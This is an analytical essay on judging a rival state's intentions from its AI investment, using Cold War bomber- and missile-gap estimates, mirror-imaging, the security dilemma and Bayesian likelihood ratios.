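# Inferring a rival's intentions from its investment in AI

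## What investment can reveal about intention

Governments study what their rivals build and buy to judge what those rivals intend to do. During the Cold War, American intelligence agencies used radar stations, intercepted messages and aerial photographs to count Soviet bombers, missiles and factories, and drew conclusions about Moscow's plans. Some of those conclusions were badly wrong. During the "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961, the agencies forecast hundreds of long-range Soviet missiles, but the Soviet Union turned out to have a handful. The United States and China now both invest heavily in artificial intelligence (AI), and analysts in each country try to infer the other's intentions from the chips it acquires and the data centres it builds.

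Suppose an analyst sees satellite images of several very large data centres under construction in a rival country. Such buildings hold specialised chips that train and run AI models, and her government wants to know what these ones are for. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how states could verify agreements on AI, estimates that a country would find it difficult to hide a facility with the computing power of 100,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), although nobody can rule out a hidden one. Researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them, and can probably trace much of the remainder. This suggests a rough upper limit, on the order of a million chips, for the largest secret cluster. Figures like these give the analyst a fair idea of the rival's computing power for AI but little idea of its purpose, because the same chips can train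 a customer-service chatbot or a model that plans air raids.

### Money, capability, plans and willingness

Arguments about a rival's investment often fail to distinguish between the money it spends, the capability it gains, the use it plans and its willingness to carry out that plan. An analyst can make a mistake when inferring each of these from the one before.

Investment can overstate or understate capability. A data centre that lacks electricity or customers is expensive but adds little to what a state can do, while a modest programme sometimes delivers more than its budget suggests. In *Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order*, Bick and Potter (2026) cite DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese AI model whose performance surprised observers in January 2025. They argue that small shifts in capital, research talent or supplies can produce breakthroughs that intelligence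 services miss when they watch only the state.

A state's capability is what it could do with the forces, technology and industry it has or will soon have, and its intention is what its leaders plan or want to do with that capability, now or later. A war plan, even if an analyst could read it, would not show whether the leaders were willing to start the war. Garthoff gives an example in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history of the CIA's work on the subject. By the 1950s Soviet strategy called for an all-out offensive into Western Europe in the event of war, either to forestall a Western attack or immediately after repelling one. American estimators recognised this plan, but they also believed, probably wrongly in Garthoff's view, that Moscow was inclined to start a war if conditions looked favourable.

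From 1946 to 1952, the American agencies formally separated intention from capability, issuing one series of estimates on whether the Soviet Union meant to start a war and another on what its forces could do in an attack. The capability papers assumed the worst case, usually eighteen months to two years ahead, and did not address how likely war was. As time passed, the agencies moved the date of greatest danger later. They also devoted nearly all their collection and analysis to capabilities, and Garthoff finds that their alarmed judgments of intention in those years rested on no concrete intelligence about intentions. Those judgments were responses to events, such as the Berlin blockade and the Korean War, and to readings of communist ideology that could equally have supported the opposite conclusion.

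Better counts of Soviet forces did not end the disagreement among US intelligence agencies over what those forces were for. In February 1960, a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint judgment of the agencies in which any of them may record its dissent, concluded that the Soviet armed forces existed primarily to deter attack. Air Force intelligence dissented, arguing that the same forces were as likely to serve a "consistent and far-reaching policy of outright military conquest" as any other purpose.

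Analysts still rely on capability, partly because they can observe it. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) used some 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to examine how British officials judged Nazi Germany and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. It found only mixed support for the idea that observers infer intentions from capabilities. The evidence better fitted selective attention, in which different observers focus on different kinds of information. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* with Yarhi-Milo, leaders trust vivid impressions, above all from face-to-face meetings, and often ignore their own experts, whereas intelligence analysts concentrate on factors such as military capability. A report on a rival's data centres may therefore influence a president less than one long conversation with the rival's leader.

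Leaders' public statements are another source, though a noisy one. Bick and Potter accept that discounting them was often reasonable, since leaders bluff and posture, but they think analysts now discount them too much. In their example, which bears directly on AI, Chinese leaders called for self-reliance in semiconductors throughout the 2010s, and many analysts dismissed the calls because they assumed China would not or could not bear the costs. Beijing then adopted sweeping industrial policies, accepted "good-enough" production standards, and got domestic 7-nanometre chips. The statements were a better guide to the long-term aim than to timing or means, about which leaders have more reason to deceive.

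### Mirror-imaging and the worst case

When analysts run out of evidence about a rival's purpose, they rely on assumptions, and the easiest one is that the rival will act as they would in its place. Heuer (1999) warns against this habit, called mirror-imaging, in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book that grew out of articles for CIA analysts. In 1977 the American agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many officials, especially those who knew the country least, dismissed it on the grounds that South Africa had no enemy against whom a nuclear bomb would be useful. In 1998 analysts assumed that fear of American economic sanctions would dissuade India's new government from testing a nuclear weapon, but India went ahead with a test. Heuer concedes that analysts with no insight into the other side's thinking may have nothing better to go on, but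 it is a mistake for them to put much confidence in the result.

Both of those errors made the rival look less dangerous than it was, and mirror-imaging can have that effect even when an agency is watching the rival's forces closely. Around 1960 the NIEs put the Soviet "requirement" for medium- and intermediate-range missiles at 250 launchers, but the force eventually reached 709. Garthoff attributes the underestimate mainly to the American habit of thinking about war between continents. American estimators saw Europe and Asia as "peripheral" theatres, and in a 1963 estimate they admitted that they had difficulty understanding why Moscow gave them such priority. Soviet leaders did not see these theatres as peripheral, because American nuclear strike forces were stationed close to Soviet territory. An American analyst today who believes that giant computing clusters are for building artificial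 general intelligence (AGI, here AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work) runs a similar risk when she looks at a Chinese one. She may be right about its purpose, but her own country's ambitions are poor evidence of China's.

Worst-case estimation pushes more consistently towards alarm. Intelligence officers hedged their judgments of the Soviet Union towards the most threatening plausible case because they believed that an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only lead their country to arm more than it needed to. It was for elected leaders to decide whether policy should prepare for the most likely threat or the gravest one, but Garthoff notes that nobody put the question to them directly. Worst-case reasoning also wrongly assumes that one's own response won't affect the rival's programme. With rare exceptions, American estimators failed to consider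 that Soviet programmes might partly be reactions to American ones, and that their own assessments could therefore increase the Soviet threat by influencing American policy.

Political scientists study this problem as the security dilemma. Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) gives the classic statement, that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. No authority above states can enforce their promises, so each must provide for its own security. A state that builds up for defence therefore looks to its rivals much like one that is preparing to attack. Jervis's *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* points out that even a government that is certain of its rival's peaceful intentions today must allow for those intentions to change, and that it cannot guarantee its own future conduct either. Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited*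 describes how the dilemma gives a rational basis to the "spiral model", in which states with compatible goals nevertheless end up in competition and even at war.

The security dilemma means that any build-up could be motivated by fear rather than aggression. Some states do arm for conquest, and a charitable reading of them would be a disaster, but an analyst cannot determine a rival's motive from the build-up alone. The rival's analysts are probably struggling with the same ambiguity. Garthoff thinks the available evidence suggests that Soviet intelligence considerably exaggerated Western belligerence. Each side always assumed in its estimates that the other would start the war.

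### Telling civilian from military use

How much an observer can learn from an investment also depends on the technology. Almost every technology is dual-use to some degree, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, so calling a technology dual-use explains little. In a 2023 paper on arms control, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe instead classified technologies along two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Integration is how widely and deeply the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. When distinguishability is low, the observer has to look closely, but high integration makes the other state reluctant to allow this because a visit to one site would expose much else.

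| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | Position of an outside observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | High: heavy guns, armour, special construction | High: ships do many military and civilian jobs | Can identify them from a distance and has little need of inspections |
| Nuclear fuel production | Low: the same plant can serve reactors or bombs | Low: few uses, on isolated sites | Needs inspectors, whom many states have admitted |
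| Drones | Low: many military models resemble civilian ones | High: many missions and industries | Needs close access that states have strong reasons to refuse |
| General-purpose AI | Low in most respects | High and rising | Faces the same double difficulty as with drones |

A technology's position on this grid can change. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space programme and the Soviet missile force shared boosters and launching facilities, so an observer could learn little about a rocket's purpose from seeing it on the pad. Over the following decade the Soviet military put its intercontinental missiles into hardened silos, while space rockets grew larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. By 1971 American analysts could readily tell the two apart, mainly because the programmes had come to need different equipment in different places, with better satellites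 playing little part.

Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, argues that AI, by contrast, is becoming cheaper and faster to convert from civilian to military use, so possessing a civilian system reveals less about what its owner means to do. The paper, which Hickey wrote at OpenAI, uses "GPT" to mean general-purpose technology. It concerns foundation models, which are large models that learn from vast and varied data and that developers then adapt to many tasks. A narrow system that steers a car needs a great deal of further work before an army can use it, and an observer has time to notice that work. A general model that answers customers' questions can analyse intelligence reports after comparatively cheap further training (fine-tuning) on a smaller, specialised set of data. This also makes it hard for a state to prove that its purpose is civilian, even when it is.

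Hickey finds that this ambiguity varies across the stages of developing a model. Distinguishability is very low for algorithms and low for data. It is slightly higher for compute, because satellites and other sensors may detect the power use and heat of large training runs, but an observer still cannot tell who will use the model. The more general the model, the lower the distinguishability. It rises once the model is installed in military hardware. Aegis, an American missile-defence system, can stop short- and medium-range missiles but performs badly against longer-range ones, so the United States could deploy it against Iran without appearing to threaten Russia's arsenal. Software that generalised across types of missile would weaken this signal, though Hickey adds that the interceptors themselves would still need rebuilding.

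The ratings in *The GPT Dilemma* are reasoned judgments. Hickey did not test whether observers could tell a military AI project from a civilian one, and some of the paper's points weaken its thesis. Armies need rugged, secure hardware, and a drone cannot wait for an answer from a distant data centre, so parts of military AI may continue to look different. Foundation models also help intelligence services combine satellite images, purchasing records and communications, which could make a rival's activity easier to interpret. Hickey leaves open which effect will be stronger. The paper also proposes a useful measure, the ratio of the gain in military capability to the gain in civilian capability that produces it. In 2024 Hickey thought this ratio was low. The closer it comes to one, the less sense it makes to classify a data centre as civilian or military, and the more its use depends on what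 its owner decides later.

### How far evidence should move the odds

Probability theory offers a way to say how much a given investment ought to change an analyst's mind. The CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick set out the method for colleagues in two articles. The central formula, in Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, is Bayes' rule in its odds form:

R = P × L

P is the prior odds, the odds in favour of a hypothesis before the new evidence arrives, and R is the revised odds afterwards. L is the likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Evidence is diagnostic when L is far from one, so the analyst asks how much better the evidence fits her theory than it fits the alternatives.

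Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst sees a 30% chance, or odds of 3 to 7, that a rival is running a crash programme in military AI. Such a programme is a build-up that takes priority over other aims and goes as fast as resources allow. She then sees that the rival has large data centres. A crash programme would very probably involve them, so she puts their probability under that hypothesis at 0.9. But a country with an ordinary, thriving AI industry would probably build them too, so she puts their probability without a crash programme at 0.6. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. Multiplying 3/7 by 1.5 gives odds of 9 to 14, a probability of about 39%.

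Suppose instead she learns that the government has ordered its leading companies to hand over their best chips to a closed military site, at great cost to their business. Even a crash programme might not go that far, so she gives the order a probability of only 0.6 if there is one. She gives it 0.05 if there isn't, because it would then be very strange. The ratio is 12, the revised odds are 36 to 7, and the probability of a crash programme rises to about 84%. The order is far stronger evidence of a crash programme than the data centres were, even though it is less likely under one, because it would be so unlikely without one.

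An analyst's conclusion also depends on their initial view. The table shows what analysts with different initial views would conclude from each of the same two pieces of evidence, taken separately.

| Initial probability of a crash programme | After the data centres (L = 1.5) | After the order on chips (L = 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 57% |
| 30% | 39% | 84% |
| 60% | 69% | 95% |

A large investment in AI may reveal very little about a rival's purpose if every plausible purpose predicts it. A sceptical analyst and an alarmed one can therefore both look at the rival's data centres and keep their views without making an error in reasoning. Heuer makes the same point with a patient's fever, which is good evidence that the patient is ill but does little to identify the illness.

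In practice, the probability of the evidence when the hypothesis is false is hard to estimate, because "no crash programme" covers many different situations. Zlotnick gives the example of a large power that threatens a small neighbour for weeks and then moves troops to the border. The troops are weak evidence of invasion, though in hindsight they look like strong evidence. The threats have already ruled out the possibility that the large power will leave its neighbour alone, and the remaining alternative, heavy pressure short of war, would also bring troops to the border. The ratio is therefore close to one, and the odds hardly move. The figure of 0.6 for the data centres has the same weakness, because it might be an average over a booming commercial industry, which would build them with probability 0.8, and a stagnant one, which would not build them at all. Once the analyst knows from other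 sources that the industry is booming, the ratio drops from 1.5 to about 1.1.

Repetition can mislead her too. If she sees five data centres and multiplies her odds by 1.5 for each, her estimate rises from 30% to about 76%. That is correct only if each building is separate evidence. If all five result from a single decision to subsidise the industry, she should count them once, and her estimate should be about 39%. In *A Theorem for Prediction*, Zlotnick advises analysts to treat items as one unit when appraising them separately would amount to double counting, as with successive photographs of the same construction site. This rule leaves an analyst with fewer pieces of evidence than items in her files, so her initial odds strongly affect the result.

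People tend to make the opposite mistake with strong evidence and underuse it. In experiments at the University of Michigan, volunteers read scenarios and judged how much more likely each event was under various hypotheses of imminent war than under peace. When their judgments implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, they typically offered 2 to 1. In 1967 the CIA tried the method on the evidence that had been available before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Starting from odds of ten to one against a Soviet shipment of strategic missiles to Cuba, the calculation reached three to one against by mid-September and even money by the end of the first week of October. The analysts who supplied the ratios already knew the outcome, which limits what the exercise can prove. Still, Zlotnick suggests that even when nobody trusts the starting odds, an analyst could use the method to report how far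 and how fast the evidence had shifted them.

An indicator (an observable fact that analysts take as evidence of a plan) is useful for judging a data centre if commercial and military builders would produce it at very different rates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists several signs that a country is earning substantial economic returns from AI, including financial data, scientific studies and public discussion of how firms use it. Heavy spending year after year without such returns would be harder to explain commercially, though a speculative bubble or a prestige project could also produce it. An AI data centre inside a military base would be stronger evidence, as would a costly signal, an act too expensive for a state with other aims to imitate. A data centre that looks commercial is weaker evidence of commercial intent. A trained model is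 a fairly small file, as Hickey observes, and it can pass from a commercial data centre to an army without any change that a satellite could photograph.

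## The bomber gap, 1955 to 1958

In the mid-1950s neither superpower had a missile that could cross an ocean, so a Soviet nuclear attack on the United States would have depended mainly on bombers, and most Soviet bombers lacked the range. The Tu-4, a copy of the American B-29, and the newer twin-jet Badger could barely reach North America even on a one-way flight. American analysts were therefore looking for a heavy bomber comparable to the B-52. They saw two, the four-engined jet Bison in 1954 and the propeller-driven Bear in 1955. For about three years US agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have several hundred of these aircraft, at one point 800. The Soviet long-range air force ended up with about 200 at most.

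### From ten aircraft to 700

The usual account begins with a Soviet deception at a Moscow air display in 1955. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history of American intelligence on Soviet strategic forces, ten Bison bombers circled the reviewing stand repeatedly, in a different formation each time. They were probably the only ten in existence, but Western observers thought they had seen at least 20. Analysts then added the usual allowance for aircraft under repair or held back, and concluded that the Soviet Union might have as many as 40.

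Analysts then had to infer a rate of production from the number of aircraft. The Bison had first appeared at the May Day parade of 1954. Ten aircraft a year later could be little more than a trial batch, but 40 would mean that a factory was already in series production, at four times the true average rate. To project a future force, analysts only had to assume that production would continue and speed up. The CIA's historians write that the display suggested a crash programme.

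The agencies had previously expected Soviet designers to progress more slowly, in steps from the Tu-4 to an equivalent of the B-36, America's huge propeller-driven bomber, and then to something like the B-52. Their June 1954 estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Main Lines of Policy Through Mid-1959*, projected about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. This was very close, since the Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in all.

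Eleven months later, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Soviet Courses of Action Through 1960* (1955) gave a far higher forecast of 400 Bisons and 300 turboprop bombers by mid-1959, and the same numbers for mid-1960. Much of this forecast came from the agencies' assumption that the total number of long-range bombers would not change. In their table, the four types add up to exactly 1,400 aircraft in every year from 1955 to 1960, so as 1,160 obsolete Tu-4s retired, other aircraft had to replace them. The force would then consist of 700 Badgers and 700 heavy bombers. The agencies conceded that they had no firm intelligence on the balance Moscow planned between types. They also assumed that the Soviet Union was making a major effort to build a massive intercontinental attack force, which a reader could easily have mistaken for a finding.

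This estimate is dated 17 May 1955, so it may predate the trick. The CIA's history places the Bison display at "Aviation Day" on one page and at May Day on the next. Aviation Day was a summer event. If the Bisons made their repeated passes then, the agencies forecast 700 heavy bombers before the display took place. The appearance of three Bears at the Tushino air show in July strengthened an existing impression of a large build-up.

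### Reasoning from Soviet requirements

In NIE 11-56, issued in March 1956 and reprinted in the CIA's history, the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears. They again forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. To reach those numbers, they expected Soviet factories to have produced some 1,160 heavy bombers by then, or roughly 25 a month from the start of 1956.

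The agencies acknowledged that, because current evidence was incomplete and sometimes fragmentary, they had also relied on "judgments of how Soviet leaders may assess their future requirements". They argued that Soviet leaders would think it essential to strengthen their ability to attack American nuclear forces. They expected that missiles would not be ready in time to carry out most of such an attack, so the Soviets would put substantial effort into long-range bombers. The agencies thus started with a plan they had attributed to Moscow and worked out how many aircraft it would need, whereas an analyst who studies investment to learn about intention would infer the plan from the aircraft.

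To calculate the size of an attack, the agencies also used planning factors "based largely on US experience". They assumed that 90% of bombers would be fit to fly, that 85% of those would take off again from forward bases in the Arctic and elsewhere, and that 80% of the bombers launched would reach the target area, or 75% if they had to refuel in flight. At these rates, about 235 of 400 Bisons would reach the United States, before any losses to American defences. The rates did not affect the estimated size of the fleet.

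The estimate also contained a good reason to doubt the forecast. Without refuelling in the air, a Bison flying from a forward base could reach only the northwestern quarter of the United States and return, and the agencies had no evidence that Soviet refuelling had got beyond experiments. A force of 400 such aircraft would need a large fleet of tankers, which nobody had seen, and probably more and longer runways at its home bases. Tankers and runways were useful indicators because a government preparing for hundreds of heavy bombers would have had to start on them early, while one with a small programme would not.

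The agencies stated in the foreword what could prove their forecast wrong. The Soviet Union might change the size or mix of its bomber force, or might find it better to concentrate on missiles, as it later did. More powerful bombs and changes in American air defences could alter the number of aircraft Moscow thought it needed. The agencies believed the forecast force was likely, but for these reasons wrote that they could not say "with confidence" that it would exist in 1959.

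### Where the figure of 800 comes from

Later writers often date the most alarming forecast to 1955. In *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy*, an essay for The Strategy Bridge, the historian Kyle Balzer writes that American estimators predicted that year that there would be nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960. But the estimate of May 1955 gives 700. The higher figure appears in the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the Continental US in Mid-1960*, dated 15 January 1957, which forecast 500 Bisons and 300 Bears. The figure may be a few months older, because a CIA memorandum of May 1957 discusses it together with projections from August 1956. The agencies had argued over the August estimate for almost three months, and the CIA's *Post-Mortem on NIE 11-4-56* (1956) lists current and future bomber strength among the hardest points to settle.

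The agencies presented 800 bombers as the probable force, not the maximum the Soviet Union could achieve. They also said they did not think Soviet leaders were building up in order to start a war at any particular date. To support the estimate, they cited the growing number of bomber regiments, the replacement of old aircraft, signs of work on refuelling, and the "apparent intent" to build a heavy bomber force. They had inferred that intent from the development of the Bison and the Bear and their arrival in the first units, but a much smaller programme would have begun in the same way.

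Army intelligence dissented on the numbers. The force had contained 40 Bisons in October 1956, so reaching 500 by mid-1960 would take more than ten new ones every month. The evidence suggested that production had been roughly constant for some time at two or three a month. The Army also argued that building tankers would leave less capacity for bombers. It proposed ranges of 180 to 500 Bisons and 240 to 300 Bears, with the lower figures based on existing production. Even those lower figures totaled 420 aircraft, at least twice the eventual force.

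The agencies had all accepted the general warning in the foreword of March 1956, but in January 1957 it appeared only in a footnote to the foreword. The intelligence chiefs of the State Department, Army, Navy and Joint Staff had asked to add the footnote, and the CIA and the Air Force did not join them.

### How the numbers came down

Better evidence began to arrive in 1956 from the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach. It photographed Soviet bomber bases, so analysts could count aircraft on the ground. According to a history of the U-2 on the C&E Museum's *Metz, France* page, the CIA began issuing new Bison production figures in November 1956 without revealing their source, and the White House used the photographs to refuse Air Force requests for more B-52s. Some members of Congress, who did not know that the U-2 existed, questioned the motives behind the lower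 figures.

The forecast of 800 is dated two months after those new figures. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957), a study of whether Moscow might be fooling the agencies, explains how this could happen. The agencies' forecast for 1960 necessarily rested "more on deduction and argument, and less on tangible evidence" than their count of existing aircraft, so even a mistake in the current count would have only a slight effect on the forecast. They meant this as reassurance that a hoax could not have misled them much, but it also meant that a correct count could not improve the forecast much.

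Evidence of deliveries from the factories gradually made the forecast untenable. A memorandum of March 1957 was titled *Downward Revision of Estimates on Soviet BISON Strength*. On 16 May the Board of National Estimates, which drafted the joint estimates at the CIA, reviewed the evidence in the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957). Soviet units probably had 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears, whereas the agencies had expected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears by the middle of that year. The programme had "again lagged" behind the estimates, and the board agreed that this cast doubt on the figure of 800. Production of the medium-range Badger was continuing at a high rate, so the force might end up with quite a different mix of aircraft.

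The board nevertheless advised against an immediate correction. It saw some inconclusive signs that Bison production was at last increasing, and preferred to wait several months and revise the bomber figures together with those for submarines and missiles. Twelve days later, in the study of deception, the agencies repeated the forecast of 500 Bisons and 300 Bears.

The next two annual estimates finally brought the forecast down. John Eisenhower, the president's son and a member of the White House staff, compared them in the *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. The 1957 estimate gave 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers for 1960, and the 1958 estimate cut this to between 100 and 200. By then the agencies believed Soviet leaders had decided, within the last year or so, not to build up their bomber force quickly with the existing models.

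| Date of estimate | Heavy bombers the agencies thought were in service | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| June 1954 | – | About 100 jets by mid-1959 |
| May 1955 | 20 Bisons, 20 Bears (authorised strength) | 400 Bisons, 300 Bears by mid-1959 |
| March 1956 | 40 Bisons, 35 Bears | 400 Bisons, 300 Bears by mid-1959 |
| January 1957 | 40 Bisons, 35 Bears | 500 Bisons, 300 Bears by mid-1960 |
| 1957, annual estimate | – | 400–600 in 1960, including tankers |
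| 1958, annual estimate | – | 100–200 in 1960, including tankers |

According to the CIA, the Soviet leadership was never as interested in heavy bombers as the West supposed, and by the late 1950s at the latest it had decided to concentrate on intercontinental missiles. It apparently was never satisfied with the Bison. Many Bisons became tankers, and about half had left service as bombers by the end of the 1960s. The Bear was a success, and about 100 remained with the long-range air force throughout the Cold War.

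### Why the forecasts were too high

Deception may have pushed up the first production estimates, but it explains little of what followed. In their 1957 study, the CIA and the other agencies noted that Moscow had neglected easy ways to raise their estimates and had let through evidence that lowered them. The fleet was also growing. On 26 April 1956, competent observers saw 22 Bisons and 12 Bears in the air together. The study was less convincing in dismissing the possibility that the Soviet Union was keeping a slow bomber programme going just to make Washington expect a large force in 1960. The agencies had no evidence against this. They thought it unlikely because Moscow needed an intercontinental force and would have to rely on bombers for some years, so it would build them. The same reasoning had produced the forecast, and the agencies admitted that they might be deceiving themselves.

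Balzer's explanation in The Strategy Bridge is mirror-imaging. The Soviet Union was a land power with little experience of long-range bombing, and after the German invasion of 1941 it worried most about another attack from Central Europe. American analysts, he argues, assumed that it would follow their own country's lead and build a large intercontinental bomber fleet. The steady output of Badgers, which were suited to targets in Europe and Asia, supports his argument. But the CIA's historians point out that long-range nuclear weapons were also central to the plans of Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. The estimators correctly judged that Moscow wanted to be able to strike the United States, but misjudged how it would do so. Soviet leaders faced the American bomber fleet but were willing to make do with a small one of their own until their missiles were ready. In 1956 the estimators had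 named a shift to missiles as a possibility, but they gave it too little weight.

The shortage of data made a large error possible but did not determine its direction. Analysts could have given a wide range, as the Army proposed, instead of a single figure. By May 1957 they had a fairly good count of the existing force, but they still kept the forecast for several months.

The Air Force stood to gain from a large Soviet threat, and for a time it did. In 1956 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson called for raising planned B-52 output from 17 a month to 20, and shortly afterwards the Air Force alarmed a Senate subcommittee with reports that Soviet bombers were being built faster than B-52s. Time's *defense airplane slowdown* reported that a year later Wilson said intelligence had overrated Soviet production and cut the target to 15. The services' readings of the 1957 estimate also matched their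 interests. Eisenhower recorded that the Air Force took the estimate's 400 to 600 aircraft to be bombers alone, the Navy favoured the bottom of the range, and the Army and Joint Staff thought the figures too high. Institutional interest probably helps explain why the high numbers lasted so long. It explains less well how they arose, because Army and Navy intelligence endorsed the forecast of 700 in both 1955 and 1956, even though their services competed with the Air Force for money.

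## The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

American agencies had only begun to doubt their bomber forecast when, in August 1957, the Soviet Union announced the successful flight of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). This was a more frightening weapon than the bomber, since nobody had a defence against it once it was in the air. In October a rocket of the same type put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Sputnik, which Americans could see in the night sky, was the more dramatic event, but RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) notes that the missile test had graver implications for American security.

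In December 1957 the agencies judged that the missile tests had "an extremely high priority" in Moscow and might already be part of a crash programme. They thought the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. Howard Stoertz, a CIA estimator, later listed the influences on these forecasts in a paper preserved in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). One was the slowing of the Soviet bomber programme, which the agencies presumed Moscow had cut back in favour of missiles. They had earlier overestimated the bomber programme, and this explanation for its slowing helped lead them to overestimate the missile programme as well.

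On 5 February 1959 Khrushchev declared that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, reports that the agency's missile analysts had found only limited new evidence that winter, yet in June they wrote a paper that accepted mass production as a fact. The CIA believed a boast that had very little basis, so this case does not fit Bick and Potter's complaint that analysts discount leaders' statements too readily.

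In February 1960 the agencies issued NIE 11-8-59, which for the first time concentrated on missiles "on launcher", meaning those with a pad ready to fire them, because missiles in storage posed no immediate threat. Parkinson and Potter compare the forecasts with the numbers that analysts established later.

| Launchers in the middle of | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
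| Agencies' joint forecast | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force dissent | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

The joint forecast was 35 to 50 times too high for mid-1961 and four to five times too high for mid-1963. The Air Force's figure for 1961 was within the joint range, so its dissent concerned the later years. Its forecast for mid-1963 was seven times too high.

### Targets, factories and tests

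The agencies admitted in NIE 11-8-59, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), that they had no direct intelligence of Soviet plans for these forces. As with the bombers, they started from what Moscow would need. They calculated how many missiles would give Soviet planners high assurance of severely damaging the bases of the Strategic Air Command, America's nuclear bomber force, along with unprotected missile sites and command posts. For mid-1961, they arrived at 225 missiles on launcher if the Soviet ICBM performed as well as the evidence allowed, and 470 if it performed as poorly as the evidence allowed. Threatening the hardened sites as well would take 480 of the better missiles or 1,340 of the worse ones.

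The agencies thought that even 480 missiles by mid-1961 would take a crash programme, and they saw no sign of one. They therefore estimated what an energetic but orderly programme might produce. They assumed that one large assembly plant would gradually reach 15 missiles a month, while construction crews would reach nine launchers a month. That gave 140 missiles on launcher by mid-1961, the low end of their well-known range. The high end, 200, assumed a second plant that would deliver its first missiles six to nine months after the first plant did. The agencies made no allowance for serious breakdowns or bottlenecks, although they recognised that such programmes usually had them.

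The agencies had to judge how much Moscow wanted the missiles in order to choose an estimate within the range. Army and Navy intelligence leaned towards the low end. The State Department, the Air Force and the Joint Staff leaned towards the high end because they believed Soviet planners would find the advantages worth the extra effort. All of them thought 1961 was the Soviet Union's best opportunity, since the United States would have growing numbers of missiles in protected sites after that. This reasoning explained why Moscow should hurry, but it was not evidence that it was doing so.

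The agencies' best evidence was that the Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM, which Americans called the SS-6. According to Parkinson and Potter, the estimate's main flaw was that the agencies did not know the Soviet Union had decided to limit deployment of that missile. The SS-6 was a good rocket, but it was a poor weapon because it weighed about 500,000 pounds (roughly twice as much as the American Atlas), depended on the railways, and burned a super-cold fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. By September 1961, the agencies had concluded that Soviet leaders chose in about 1958 to deploy only a few of these missiles and to press on with a smaller successor. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reproduces the estimate containing that conclusion.

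Continued testing was poor evidence against a Soviet decision to build only a few missiles, because even a small force needs missiles that work and the same rocket launched Soviet spacecraft. The tests were strong evidence that the Soviet Union was developing an ICBM, but they were about equally likely whether it planned to deploy ten missiles or several hundred (a likelihood ratio close to one).

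### Signs of a smaller programme

Some of the evidence available in 1959 and 1960 did distinguish between the two possibilities. In August 1959 Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, reconvened the Hyland panel, a group of missile experts from industry and the armed services. When the panel had met the previous November, the Soviet Union had carried out ten ICBM tests, and the members expected another 20 to 30 by July. They now counted only 15 more. A government in a great hurry would probably have tested more often, so the panel concluded that the programme was proceeding at a "deliberate" pace. The shortfall changed the panel's view of Soviet urgency much more than its view of Soviet aims, and it still expected Moscow to deploy as many as 400 to 500 missiles, possibly by late 1962.

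The search for launch sites was more damaging to the forecasts. The Air Force had briefed the heads of the other agencies from its long list of suspected sites, and an interagency committee had to ask for the supporting material in writing. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 locations. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. It rated none as probable and four as possible, left twelve undetermined, and rated the rest doubtful or negative. One of the four possible sites, Plesetsk in northern Russia, turned out to be an SS-6 base.

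Two CIA analysts, Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles in the United States, and used the answers to estimate what a Soviet programme of 500 missiles would require. Inlow concluded that it would involve numerous factories and hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps as many as 500,000. The analysts could attribute the missing launch sites to gaps in their photographic coverage, but they could not explain how a workforce of that size had left no trace.

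Reasoning from American experience had misled analysts about what Moscow wanted during the bomber gap, but it helped here because Proctor and Inlow used it to work out what a large missile force physically requires. Pouring concrete, laying rail spurs and building fuel plants takes similar resources in any country, whatever its leaders believe. Soviet builders might have managed with simpler sites and fewer people, but the estimate left room for a large error, since even a tenth of the estimated workforce would have been 50,000 people.

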